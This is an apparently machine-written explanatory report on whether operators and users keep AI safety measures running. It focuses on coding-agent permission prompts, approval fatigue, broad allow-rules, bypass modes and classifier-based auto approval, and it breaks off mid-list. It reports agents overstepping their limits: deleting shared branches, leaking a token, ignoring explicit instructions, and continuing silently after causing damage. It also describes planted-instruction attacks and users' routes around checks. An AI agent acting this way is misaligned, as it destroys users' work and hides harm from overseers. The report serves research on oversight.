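# Whether operators and users adopt AI safety measures

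## What counts as adopting a safety measure, and how studies measure it

An AI safety measure is any rule, tool, prompt, filter or check meant to prevent harm from an AI system. The term also covers AI tools that guard against human error, such as a program that scans a doctor's notes and flags a doubtful prescription. Before release, developers usually judge a measure by a designer's metric, a figure they can compute without any users, such as the share of dangerous actions that a detector catches. A measure can score well on this metric and still protect nobody, because most measures work only if somebody leaves them running, reads what they display and acts on it.

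*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) places safety in the "deployment stack", meaning the model and the tools, interfaces, staff and institutions around it. The paper points out that an organisation can formally require human review while its reviewers lack the time, evidence or authority to overrule anything. It is a perspective piece without new data, so it doesn't show how often this happens. Essayists writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute draw a comparison with car makers, who must allow for "ordinary abuse", meaning foreseeable kinds of driving that a law or contract forbids. By that standard, approving an AI system's requests without reading them is ordinary abuse of the approval prompt, and the prompt's designer should have expected it.

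### Who applies a measure, and what adoption means

The designer builds the measure and reports its metric. The operator is the organisation or staff member who deploys, configures or administers the AI system, and the user is the person who works with the system and encounters the measure in daily use. One person can be both operator and user, as when a programmer installs a coding agent (an AI program that edits files and runs commands) on a private laptop. In a hospital, by contrast, managers buy a tool, a technical department sets its thresholds, and a nurse receives the warnings.

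Measures also differ in whether they restrain an AI system or use AI to check people's decisions, and this changes the risk of ignoring them. A permission prompt restrains a coding agent, so a user who ignores it is exposed to a danger the agent introduced. At Penda Health in Kenya, where AI checks clinicians' decisions, a clinician who ignores the check falls back on ordinary practice, with whatever errors it already had.

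In the rest of this report, adoption means sustained use of a measure, as intended, by the people who must apply it. Buying a tool, or using it keenly for only the first week, does not count. People can fall short of adoption in five ways.

Some safety measures may not be adopted at all. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compared ways of asking users to approve an agent's actions. Only one, risk-adaptive screening, which matches interruptions to the risk of each action, was claimed to combine low fatigue with high security. The paper found no production system using it as of May 2026, but that finding may already be out of date. By August, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) described coding agents on the market that combine permission rules with automated review.

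Other measures stay on until somebody switches them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) sorted 290 reports about AI agents and users' files, and counted weak user review among the causes in 105. In 80 reports, the agent's actions were approved automatically. Some users had turned on "YOLO mode", which lets the agent do anything without asking, to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. These are counts of reports, so they don't give a rate for users in general.

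A workaround leaves the measure formally in place. Sasse's *Designing for the Human Element in Security* lists "mouse-jigglers and dipping birds", gadgets that imitate a person at the desk so the screen never locks. An audit of the settings would still find the screen lock enabled on every machine.

People may also obey a measure without attending to it. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier experiment in which participants saw the same dialog box many times in quick succession before the experimenters changed its text. Only 14% recognised the change immediately.

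Finally, people may use a measure carefully but for a job it does not suit. For example, a team might run a filter built for short English messages on long documents in other languages, and assume the documents are safe if the filter flags nothing.

An operator can find the first two failures by checking the configuration. Workarounds, inattention and misapplication look like compliance in the records, so an operator who counts installations will overestimate adoption.

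### False alarms and the share of danger stopped

A detector's recall is the share of dangerous cases that it catches. Its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, and its precision is the share of its warnings that are correct. Designers tend to quote recall, but users notice how often the warnings are correct, and precision can be much lower than recall when danger is rare.

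Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of a coding agent's actions is dangerous, and that a detector has a recall of 90%. Of 100,000 actions, 100 are dangerous and 99,900 are harmless.

| Over 100,000 actions (invented figures) | False-alarm rate 5% | False-alarm rate 0.4% |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions caught | 90 | 90 |
| False alarms | 4,995 | about 400 |
| All warnings | 5,085 | about 490 |
| Precision | about 1.8% | about 18% |

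In general, with a share *p* of dangerous actions, recall *r* and false-alarm rate *f*:

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

When *p* is very small, false alarms far outnumber correct warnings unless the false-alarm rate is also very small. Perfect recall would raise the 5% detector's precision only from 1.8% to 2.0%. For half of all warnings to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall below 0.1%. A user whose agent takes 200 actions a day would get about ten warnings a day from the 5% detector, with about one correct warning every six days and 55 wrong ones in between. At the extreme, a prompt that asks permission for every action has 100% recall and a 100% false-alarm rate, so its precision equals the share of dangerous actions, here 0.1%.

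How much danger a measure stops in use depends on two further shares, which no designer can read off a test set:

protection = share of time active × recall × share of correct warnings that people act on

Two more invented tools show how a tool with higher recall, the designer's metric, can still protect users less. The first has a recall of 90%, but users keep it active half the time and heed 14% of its warnings (the same share as noticed the changed dialog box). It stops 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.14, or about 6% of dangers. The second has a recall of 70%, but it is active 95% of the time and users heed 60% of its warnings, so it stops about 40%. Raising the first tool's recall to 99% would increase its protection only from 6.3% to 6.9%, whereas doubling the share of warnings that users heed would double its protection.

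Multiplying the terms assumes that dangers are equally common whether the tool is on or off, which is often false. If programmers disable prompts mainly for long unattended runs, and those runs carry most of the risk, the true figure is lower than the formula gives. The formula has no separate term for the false-alarm rate, but false alarms affect the other terms because people who get many of them switch the tool off more often and heed it less.

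### Why people refuse

The main explanations of why users refuse safety measures come from computer security, where researchers studied ignored warnings and weak passwords long before AI agents existed. In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, Herley (2009) argues that users weigh the effort of following security advice against the harm it would prevent, and that they are often right to refuse. This contradicts the usual view that they are lazy. He gives the example of an attack that hits 1% of users a year and takes each victim ten hours to clean up. Averaged over all users, that is a tenth of an hour per person per year, or about one second a day. Advice that takes longer than that to follow each day uses more time than it saves, even if it works perfectly.

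Herley then made the comparison with real figures. PayPal's fraud losses of $8.8 million, spread over 70 million active users, came to about 13 cents each a year, or about a minute's earnings at the minimum wage. American rules limited a customer's liability for an unauthorised transfer to $50 if the customer reported it within two days, and large banks promised to refund everything. Users were therefore being asked to spend effort on a loss that mostly fell on somebody else. As far as he could determine, every browser warning users saw about a faulty security certificate was a false positive.

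The calculation shows that much of the advice of 2009 took more of users' time, as a group, than it was worth. It is weaker evidence of how users think, because Herley assumed that they implicitly weigh the effort against the harm and did not test whether they do. His conclusion also depends on the harm being small. If an incident took up 1,000 hours of its victim's time instead of ten, the most time a measure could justifiably take would rise to more than a minute and a half a day, and many measures would take less than that. The incentive problem is harder to remove. If a coding agent's mistake would hurt a company's customers but only the programmer loses time to the prompt, refusing the measure can make sense for the programmer and be bad for everyone else.

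*The Compliance Budget* (Beautement, Sasse and Wonham, 2008) reports interviews with 17 employees of two large commercial organisations about why they did or did not follow security policies. The employees weighed the drawbacks and benefits to themselves, and what they took to be the drawbacks and benefits to their employer. The paper adds the idea of a budget to this simple weighing. A person will put up with only so much security work, and each task draws on the same allowance. Sasse's summary of the interviews adds that the perceived burden matters more than the measurable burden, and that the burden accumulates from task to task. This burden includes the effort of the security task itself and the failures, delays and restarts it causes in the work a person is trying to do. Herley similarly describes users' effort for security as exhausted by the sheer volume of advice.

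Seventeen interviews can suggest that such a budget exists, but not how large it is or whether it refills overnight. University College London's *Human-centred security policy*, the university's own account of this research and its influence, cites a larger follow-up with about 100 interviews in each of two large organisations. Where official security procedures were unworkable, employees had created "shadow security", their own compromise between protecting information and getting the job done. This kind of refusal is often partial and well-meant, and an operator can use it to find out where the official measure gets in the way.

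People pay less attention to repeated warnings even when they haven't decided to refuse them. Psychologists call this habituation. According to the theory that Vance and colleagues use, the brain forms a model of a warning when a person first sees it and automatically compares later warnings with that model. If they match, the person responds to the remembered warning and hardly looks at the one on the screen. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, a review of the field, cites a study in which the time people spent on a repeated message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 after three exposures.

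Vance and colleagues tracked people's responses to repeated warnings over days and weeks, whereas the eleven earlier studies they list all tested people at a single point in time. Their first experiment used brain scans and eye tracking to measure attention to warnings over a five-day working week. Attention fell during the day and partly recovered overnight, but still declined over the week. In the second experiment, participants saw permission warnings when they installed apps on their own mobile devices over three weeks, and their adherence to the warnings dropped substantially. In both experiments, some warnings changed their appearance each time they were shown, with a new colour, a symbol or a small animation. Attention to these warnings declined less, and adherence to them was still high after three weeks.

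That last result helps to separate the explanations. A warning in a new colour takes as much effort to read as the old one and prevents the same harm, so weighing effort against benefit can hardly explain the difference in adherence on its own. The explanations also suggest different fixes. If Herley is right, the designer should make the measure more accurate or reduce the effort it takes. If the compliance budget is the constraint, an operator could improve adherence to an AI safeguard by dropping an unrelated chore, such as a monthly password change. If habituation is the cause, people should see fewer or more varied warnings, but the designer may not control how many they see. Experiments in *The Fog of Warnings* indicate that habituation to ordinary notifications carries over to security warnings that look or behave like them, even when people can consciously tell the two apart.

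### What each kind of study can show

Usage logs record what large numbers of people did over long periods, but not why they did it. When users of a coding agent approve almost every request, the agent may have earned their trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may equally reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving. Logs also do not show whether an approved action was dangerous. A refusal may only have delayed the action, because agents are built to look for another route after a denial.

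In a planted-danger test, researchers insert the danger themselves, so they know what was dangerous. This makes it the most direct way to estimate the share of correct warnings that people act on. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* uses a simulated agent that takes actions beyond the user's request. It compares permission rules written by users with approval of each action and with automated review. For each arrangement, it measures how much of the overreach is blocked, whether the actions the task required still go through, how many prompts appear, and how much time the user spends intervening.

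The weakness of such tests is that dangerous actions are far more common in them than in real work. If 1 action in 1,000 were dangerous, as in the example above, a participant would have to review about 1,000 actions to see one, so researchers include many more. This raises the precision of the warnings and probably keeps participants more alert than they would be at work. Participants may also have nothing of their own at stake. Vance and colleagues similarly criticize earlier laboratory studies for packing an unrealistic number of warnings into a short session.

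Interviews and workplace observation can show why people act as they do and reveal workarounds that logs don't record. They are poor at measuring how often something happens, and people's accounts of their own motives need some caution. In one laboratory study that Vance and colleagues summarise, 81% of participants ignored a download warning, and 56% of those later blamed daily exposure to warnings. That may be true, but it is also a convenient explanation to give afterwards. Observation depends less on memory, but people tend to follow the rules when they know they are being watched.

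A before-and-after comparison tests whether accidents or errors fell after a safety measure was introduced. These comparisons are common because operators can run them without outside help. But other changes in the same months can also affect the results, such as the developer updating the model, staff leaving, or the mix of work shifting. Operators also tend to introduce safeguards after an unusually bad period, and the next period would probably have been better anyway. A comparison group without the measure partly addresses these problems, provided the two groups were alike to begin with.

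In a cluster-randomised trial, researchers randomly choose which whole groups, such as clinics or teams, receive the measure. They randomise groups because colleagues share habits and talk to each other, so a measure given to one person can affect others. If the researchers analyse every group as assigned, whether or not its members used the measure, the result reflects how often people switch it off or ignore it in practice. Of the designs in this section, this one gives the best evidence on whether introducing a measure reduces harm. It is expensive because precision depends heavily on the number of groups, and trials must be very large to study rare harms. A null result could mean that the measure missed the dangers or that people ignored its warnings, and researchers need logs or interviews collected alongside the trial to determine which happened.

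Public-health researchers had the same problem with programmes that worked in trials but became less effective in practice, and in 1999 they proposed a checklist called RE-AIM. Reach is the share of the intended people who take part, and how typical they are. Effectiveness is the change in outcomes, including unwanted ones. Adoption, in a narrower sense than the one used here, is the share of organisations and staff who take up the programme. Implementation is how faithfully and consistently they deliver it, and at what cost. Maintenance is whether the programme lasts. Applied to a permission prompt, the checklist covers which users see it, whether fewer harmful actions go through, which employers require it, whether people read it, and whether they still read it after six months. The designer's metric measures none of these, though recall contributes to effectiveness.

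### How far AI benchmarks cover working conditions

Evaluations of AI systems seldom ask such questions. Jafari Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias and colleagues (2025), in *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims*, reviewed 84 papers from January 2023 to April 2025 on the evaluation of AI agents. Technical measures such as task success appeared in 83% of them, and human-centred measures such as trust or fit with existing work appeared in 30%. Only 15% had both, and 5% tracked anything over time. These percentages are best taken as rough, because the paper also reports human-centred measures in 34% of academic papers and 57% of industry papers. Both figures exceed the overall 30%, which is impossible if every paper belongs to one group or the other.

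Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, audited 16 benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks on which developers score and compare models. Two trained outside coders marked each benchmark on eight dimensions, from 0 (absent) to 2 (explicitly measured). On workflow and oversight realism, a benchmark gets full marks only if policies, review arrangements, limits of authority or accountability help determine what counts as success. Only τ-bench, in which an AI agent deals with simulated customers under a company's rules, got full marks. Ten others got partial marks and five got zero. All 16 scored zero on another dimension, which covers whether a benchmark tests how well a system helps its user check the output.

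The partial marks look generous. Under the written criteria, a benchmark earns a 1 by including a task workflow or the use of tools, yet the coders gave a 1 to Arena-Hard, a set of difficult chatbot prompts, because the prompts came from real users. Realistic questions improve a test, but they reveal little about whether an employee reads a warning. However, Vishwarupe and colleagues chose benchmarks for their influence and took their dimensions largely from research on human-computer interaction, and they accept that other criteria would give different results. Most of the 16 benchmarks test models, so the audit is only indirect evidence about how designers test filters or approval tools.

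Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that the usage data companies already collect on deployed products, such as clicks, retention and completed tasks, measures whether a product serves the company's aims, not whether users can check its answers. They also ran a small experiment, without users, on 180 transcripts from three models under four sets of instructions. One set told the model to state its assumptions and uncertainties and to offer ways of checking the answer. With these instructions, Claude Opus 4.7's average score for helping users verify answers rose from 0.42 to the maximum of 2, while GPT-4o's stayed at 0.33. A designer who tested the instructions only on Claude would have missed this difference.

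## Permission prompts in coding agents

Developers give a coding agent a task in ordinary language, and its language model reads and edits files and runs commands until it finishes or gets stuck. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two widely used examples. An agent usually runs on the developer's machine with the developer's privileges, so unless something restricts it, a mistaken command can delete or leak anything the developer could.

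A permission prompt pauses the agent before an action until the developer approves or refuses it. The prompt does not need to detect danger, so its protection depends entirely on how the developer responds in the next few seconds.

### When agents ask

*When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026) lists prompts as one kind of checkpoint, along with permission modes, lists of allowed and forbidden commands, and flags that suppress prompts. The agent's software enforces some checkpoints, but others are only written instructions telling the model to ask first. Such instructions are unreliable. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* collected 290 public reports of file misuse. In 38, the model ignored an explicit instruction. In 28, the instruction had dropped out of the text available to the model when the software condensed a long session.

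The same study compared the default rules that six agents apply when they read and write files with their built-in tools.

| Agent | Files inside the project | Files outside the project |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Asks before writing | Asks |
| Codex CLI | Allows | Asks before reading, refuses writing |
| OpenCode | Allows | Asks |
| Gemini CLI | Asks before writing | Refuses |
| Cursor | Allows | Allows |
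| VS Code Copilot | Asks before writing | Refuses |

These rules do not cover shell commands, the typed instructions that run programs, delete files or install packages. Most of the agents compare each command with a list of patterns to decide whether to ask for permission. Claude Code came with about 150 patterns, OpenCode with 10 and Cursor with none. An agent that is not allowed to open a file with its own tool can often print the same file with a shell command, and this gap contributed to 77 of the 290 reports.

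According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans have used a classifier by default since 14 August. The classifier is a model that approves or blocks actions in the developer's place. Enterprise customers kept manual prompts as their default for the time being, and other users can switch back to them.

### What the prompt should stop

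Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March 2026, gives four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous. The agent may go further than the developer wanted while trying to help, or misjudge what an action will affect. It may follow instructions that an attacker planted in a file or web page. It may also pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic said at the time that it did not see this last behavior in practice.

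The company's internal incident log contains examples of the first kind. Agents deleted branches (parallel versions of a project) from a shared server after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's login token to a computing cluster, and tried to alter a live database. In a case adapted from the log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and it issued a command to delete branches on the shared server. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. The main argument for asking a person is that the user knows what they meant, which no one could determine from the text of the command.

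*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined the impact described in 207 reports of confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack. Agents overwrote files in 44% of them, deleted files in 39% and leaked secrets in 17%. Among the reports that showed whether recovery was possible, 40% involved permanent loss. Among those that showed the agent's reaction, 68% had the agent carrying on as if nothing had gone wrong. People are more likely to publish a disaster than a near miss, so these shares do not represent agents' mistakes in general. They still show why a check before the action is valuable, since the agent often will not report the damage afterwards and the developer may be unable to undo it.

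### One session from the developer's side

Suppose a developer opens Claude Code in her project folder, with manual prompts on, and asks it to replace an outdated date library. The agent reads the code, which it can do without permission, and presents a plan. She notices that the plan would change the billing module, sends it back with a correction, and accepts the second version.

The agent then asks to edit a file. She looks at the change and approves it, then approves a request to run the tests. Two tests fail, so the agent asks to edit another file and then to run the tests again with different options. After half an hour she has answered forty requests, all harmless. The agent waits for each answer, so answering slowly delays her work, while a quick "yes" has no downside that she can see. At the forty-first prompt she picks the option that stops further questions about that kind of command.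 A week later she wants to go to lunch during a long task, so she starts it with the checks off.

The session is invented, but *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* reproduces a real prompt of the kind she would have been reading. A user asked Codex to replace one word with another in a single file. The prompt displayed a shell script that checked whether the file existed, used the text-editing program sed to replace the word, and searched the file for the result. It changed nothing else. Below the script, Codex offered to stop asking about `sed -i`, the command for changing files in place. The user had to read a line of code to check a one-word edit, and could have authorised many other edits with the same keypress.

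### Approval rates and workarounds

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, but neither post explains the increase. Developers may have become less attentive, the models may have made fewer bad requests, or the mix of users may have changed.

Users treated plans very differently from commands, rejecting 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, according to Anthropic. Plans are easier to judge because they arrive before the work starts and describe the task in words. Developers also have a reason to check them, since a bad plan wastes their own time. But developers may reject a plan just to ask for a better one, so the 39% does not show that they look for danger in plans.

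The August article also reports that, by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one allow-rule for shell commands, a setting that lets matching commands run without a prompt. Some rules are narrow, such as one that permits a code formatter. Others permit any Python program, which in practice permits almost any action, because a Python program can delete files or send data as easily as a shell command can.

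Anthropic says that "5%" allow any shell command and "another 43%" have broad rules of the Python kind, but it is unclear what these are percentages of. If they are percentages of all active users, 48% of active users have a rule that removes most of the protection, and nearly everyone who writes allow-rules has at least one broad one. If they are percentages of users who have written a rule, the two groups make up about 24% of active users. The article adds that "that share" was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks, but it is also unclear which share this is.

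Anthropic reports that 62% of users had either used the mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. This figure combines people who once silenced a harmless request with people who routinely turn off all checks, so it is a poor measure of how many users are unprotected. The more useful figure is that 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed, so permission prompts gave no protection in those sessions, however carefully the developer would have read them.

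### Does a 97% approval rate show inattention?

If nearly all requests are safe, careful and careless developers will both have high approval rates, so the rate can't be used to tell them apart. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 1 request in 1,000 is dangerous. A developer who refused exactly the dangerous requests would approve 99.9% of prompts, and one who never read anything would approve 100%. The observed rate, 97%, is lower than both. If that assumption is roughly right, developers made about 29 of every 30 refusals for some other reason, such as wanting a different approach.

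The share of dangerous requests is unknown but probably small. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, February 2026) estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions on the company's public API appeared irreversible. The estimate covers all actions, not just those that trigger a prompt, and Claude classified them. Many irreversible actions are also ones the user asked for, such as sending an email.

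In August 2026, Anthropic published a planted-danger test of whether people notice dangerous permission prompts. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 paid testers, who worked in an environment built for the study rather than on their own projects. They knew that it was a coding study and that the vendor was evaluating them, but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

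Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic's classifier judged the same commands and blocked 937 (89%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. Both stopped the command in 137 cases and allowed it in the other 110.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
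| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers would have added little as a second check on the classifier. They caught 6 (about 5%) of the 116 commands that it allowed, so combining the two would have raised the number caught only from 937 to 943. People might do better if they saw only the cases that a classifier flagged as doubtful, because they would face far fewer prompts.

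Testers also caught fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, refusing about 17% of those that appeared early but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's block rate stayed the same. The decline fits approval fatigue, though the article does not report whether the vendor randomized the position of the planted prompt or how many testers reached 50 prompts. If hasty testers got through more prompts than careful ones, their larger share of the late results would explain some of the decline.

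Unlike in many planted-danger tests, each tester saw only one dangerous command among many ordinary ones, so repeated threats did not put them on alert. The sample is large enough that chance alone would move the 13.6% figure by only about two percentage points in either direction.

It has two larger weaknesses. Anthropic commissioned the study, sells the product that contains the classifier, and published the result in the article announcing the classifier as the new default. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose. People may look harder when they could delete a month of their own work than when they are working on a stranger's practice project, and some testers may have assumed, correctly, that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. But they also knew that somebody was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. The exact 13.6% therefore should not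 be applied to working developers. Still, it seems unlikely that the artificial setting accounts for most of the 910 approvals, as it would have to if developers pay good attention at work.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those under the classifier. This shows that harmful actions get past manual approval outside a laboratory. The comparison between the two modes is weaker evidence because users chose their own mode, possibly based on the work they were doing.

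The experiment and the settings data can be combined in the formula from the previous section to estimate roughly how much the prompts protect. The estimate uses a recall of 100%, because a prompt appears for every action, and a time active of 75%, because a quarter of sessions start with the checks bypassed. With the share of dangers that people act on at 13.6%, the prompts would stop about 10% of dangerous actions. This figure would be lower with allow-rules or if risky work were concentrated in the bypassed sessions, and higher if developers were more careful at work than in a test. Even if working developers were three times as attentive as the testers, the prompts would stop only about 31%.

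This estimate is for typical users. In its March post, Anthropic conceded that someone who carefully reviews every action would arguably lose protection by switching to the classifier. In August, it still recommended that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### What independent studies found

Three studies by researchers outside Anthropic are relevant to the same question. They cover developers who use agents in their own work, but none measured how often developers catch a dangerous request.

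Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers in August and September about how often they approved each of seven types of agent action without close review. Sixty-four percent often did so for at least one type. By type, the share ranged from 21% for reading secrets or other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or other connected services.

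Of the 105 respondents who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 64 (61%) still often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 65 (67%) of the other 97. The difference was not statistically significant, although a sample of this size could miss a moderate one. Code review can't replace reading prompts, because a command that copies a password to another server may leave no trace in the finished code. Only 20% of respondents kept or audited a log of what their agents did, so the prompt may have been most respondents' only chance to notice such an action.

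Of respondents who knew of security or privacy incidents involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The association remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Knowing about incidents probably does not make people careless. People who give agents more freedom may also see more incidents, or may rely on other ways of monitoring them. Still, the result does not support the idea that telling developers about the dangers would make them read permission prompts.

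These are self-reports, and approving a familiar, low-risk action without close review can be sensible. The survey also did not cover allow-rules, which remove some prompts.

*Let the Agent Do It?* reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a subsequent survey of 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved them by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). A third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time. The sample may overrepresent people with strong opinions about permissions, because participation was voluntary and recruitment ran partly through online communities for developers.

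Nearly half of these respondents said they read carefully, but fewer than one in seven of Anthropic's testers refused the planted command. The two groups were different people in different settings, so the gap does not measure how much developers overrate themselves. It is still a reason not to treat a developer's claim of careful reading as evidence that they would catch a dangerous command.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* lists weak user review, mostly automatic approval, among the causes in 105 of 290 published accident reports. In 31 reports, the prompt gave the user too little information to judge the action. The agent's software was a cause in 218 reports, and the model's errors were a cause in 168. Inattentive approval usually does harm only in combination with another cause, since the agent must first attempt something dangerous.

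### Why developers approve

The usual explanation is the number of prompts, and there is good evidence for it. In Anthropic's experiment, detection fell by about two thirds between the early prompts and those after the fiftieth. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, one interviewee complained that without blanket approval "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after seeing many similar requests, as habituation theory predicts. Anthropic also reports that the company Gusto adopted the classifier because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely.

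Fatigue within a session can't explain most of the misses, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. If sharply reducing the number of prompts kept every user as alert as these testers were at the start, users would still approve most dangerous commands. The testers may have brought the habit with them from years of clicking through dialog boxes. If so, fewer prompts in one product would help slowly or not at all, because other software would keep reinforcing the habit.

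Prompts may also fail because they show a command but not its consequences. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean`, a command programmers commonly use to delete temporary files. What it deletes depends on a separate file in the project. In one project it removes a folder of temporary files, and in another it removes the source code and the project's entire history. The prompt would look identical in both cases, so even a developer who read it carefully would have to open the other file to tell them apart.

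The paper tests automated approvers rather than people. It uses pairs of tasks with the same request and command, but the underlying program is destructive in one version and harmless in the other. Approvers that relied on the text tended to block both versions or neither. People who see only the command also lack the information to tell the two versions apart.

This explanation covers different failures from fatigue. It accounts for reports in which a user approved an innocuous-looking command that ran harmful code, but not for the planted-command experiment, where the danger was plain in the text. The two problems may reinforce each other, because a developer who often can't tell from a prompt what will happen has less reason to read the next one.

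There is some indirect evidence that people make better approval decisions when they can see an action's consequences. In a survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line displays of changes to the code) were less likely to approve four types of action without close review, including destructive commands and reading secrets. The researchers suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check, but cautious people may also be more likely both to inspect diffs and to review actions closely. Of the 76 such pairs of habits tested, six showed significant associations. One of these went in the opposite direction, with developers who consulted documentation being more likely to let agents read secrets without close review. The researchers list the idea that previewing an action's effects would improve decisions as an open hypothesis.

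Time pressure comes up repeatedly in the interviews. One practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* said that with three hours to deliver something, "I'm not going to read anything". Another often approved requests without much thought when rushing to finish. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, half of respondents agreed that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Those who agreed more strongly also tended to feel more pressure to keep up with others, but the correlation was weak (0.21) and was about approving code rather than actions. Time pressure probably makes approval less careful, but none of these studies varied people's deadlines, so they don't establish by how much.

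The most charitable explanation is that developers trust the agent because its work has improved enough to need less checking. Within Anthropic, Claude Code's success rate on users' hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Developers also say they check selectively. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 76.6% said they looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 82.2% were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, where a mistake can do less damage.

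Trust does not fully explain why developers approve requests without close review, because they do this for dangerous requests as well as routine ones. Developers in the Wu, Wermke and colleagues survey were less likely to do so for access to secrets than for access to the internet, which fits the trust explanation, but a fifth of them often did so even for secrets. Respondents who worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported more approval without close review than others for six of the seven types of action. In Anthropic's experiment, most people approved an obviously dangerous command. Trust may well explain why developers stop reading requests, but once they stop, they can no longer tell which requests deserve it.

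### Watching the agent instead of approving each step

Experienced developers may have moved from approving each action to interrupting the agent. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, Anthropic compared Claude Code users by how many sessions they had completed. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved every action automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to more than 40%. But more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.

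In Anthropic's interpretation, new users approve each step, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. The independent surveys are consistent with this. In Wu, Wermke and colleagues' sample, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, and in *Let the Agent Do It?*, 69.2% reported interrupting, redirecting or stopping the agent. If Anthropic's interpretation is right, some developers who switch off the prompts still supervise their agents, and counting approvals would underestimate how closely they do so.

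The rise in interruptions has other possible causes, some of which Anthropic mentions. Experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more correction. Claude Code's default settings also steered new users towards approving each step. And developers who have turned the prompts off can object only by interrupting, so part of the increase may be objections that would otherwise have been refusals at a prompt.

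It is also doubtful that the interruptions do much for safety. The most common reason Anthropic listed for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, followed at 17% by the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much. Users also commonly interrupted because they had received enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. Stopping a dangerous action was not among the common reasons listed. When Wu, Wermke and colleagues asked developers why they intervened, 65% said the agent had misunderstood the task or taken the wrong direction, and 34% said it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

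Watching also gives the developer less time to prevent harm than a prompt does. A prompt holds the action back until the developer answers, but an agent running without prompts can delete a folder before anyone has read the line announcing it. A developer who is watching can interrupt a mistake that builds up over several minutes, such as an unwanted redesign, but is unlikely to stop a single irreversible command in time. Watching also requires somebody to be at the screen. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 40.2% of respondents said that they sometimes let the agent run with little active monitoring, and in those runs neither a prompt nor the developer's attention protects the files.

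## Automated approval in place of permission prompts

A coding agent that runs unattended needs a safety check that works without a person present. In spring 2026, Anthropic released such a check, called auto mode, and OpenAI released one called Auto-review. In both, a second AI model approves or blocks the agent's riskier actions, so the developer seldom has to answer a prompt.

Both companies treated interruptions as a safety problem as well as a nuisance. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) lists three ways frequent prompts made users of OpenAI's Codex less safe. Some users switched to Full Access mode, which removes the restrictions on the agent's environment. Others approved commands they did not fully understand. A "sizable minority" inside OpenAI wrote rules that allowed every command beginning with "python". One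 user's settings file permanently allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex with its checks off.

If friction leads people to switch off a safeguard, its designers need to measure how often it obstructs harmless work as well as how much danger it prevents. Both companies did this before release, using records of their own employees' sessions.

### How auto mode decides

In its March engineering post, Anthropic describes how the software deals with each action that the agent proposes.

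1. The software allows tools that cannot change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, and any command that matches one of the user's narrow allow-rules. While auto mode is on, it ignores rules that would permit almost anything, such as those allowing any Python program.
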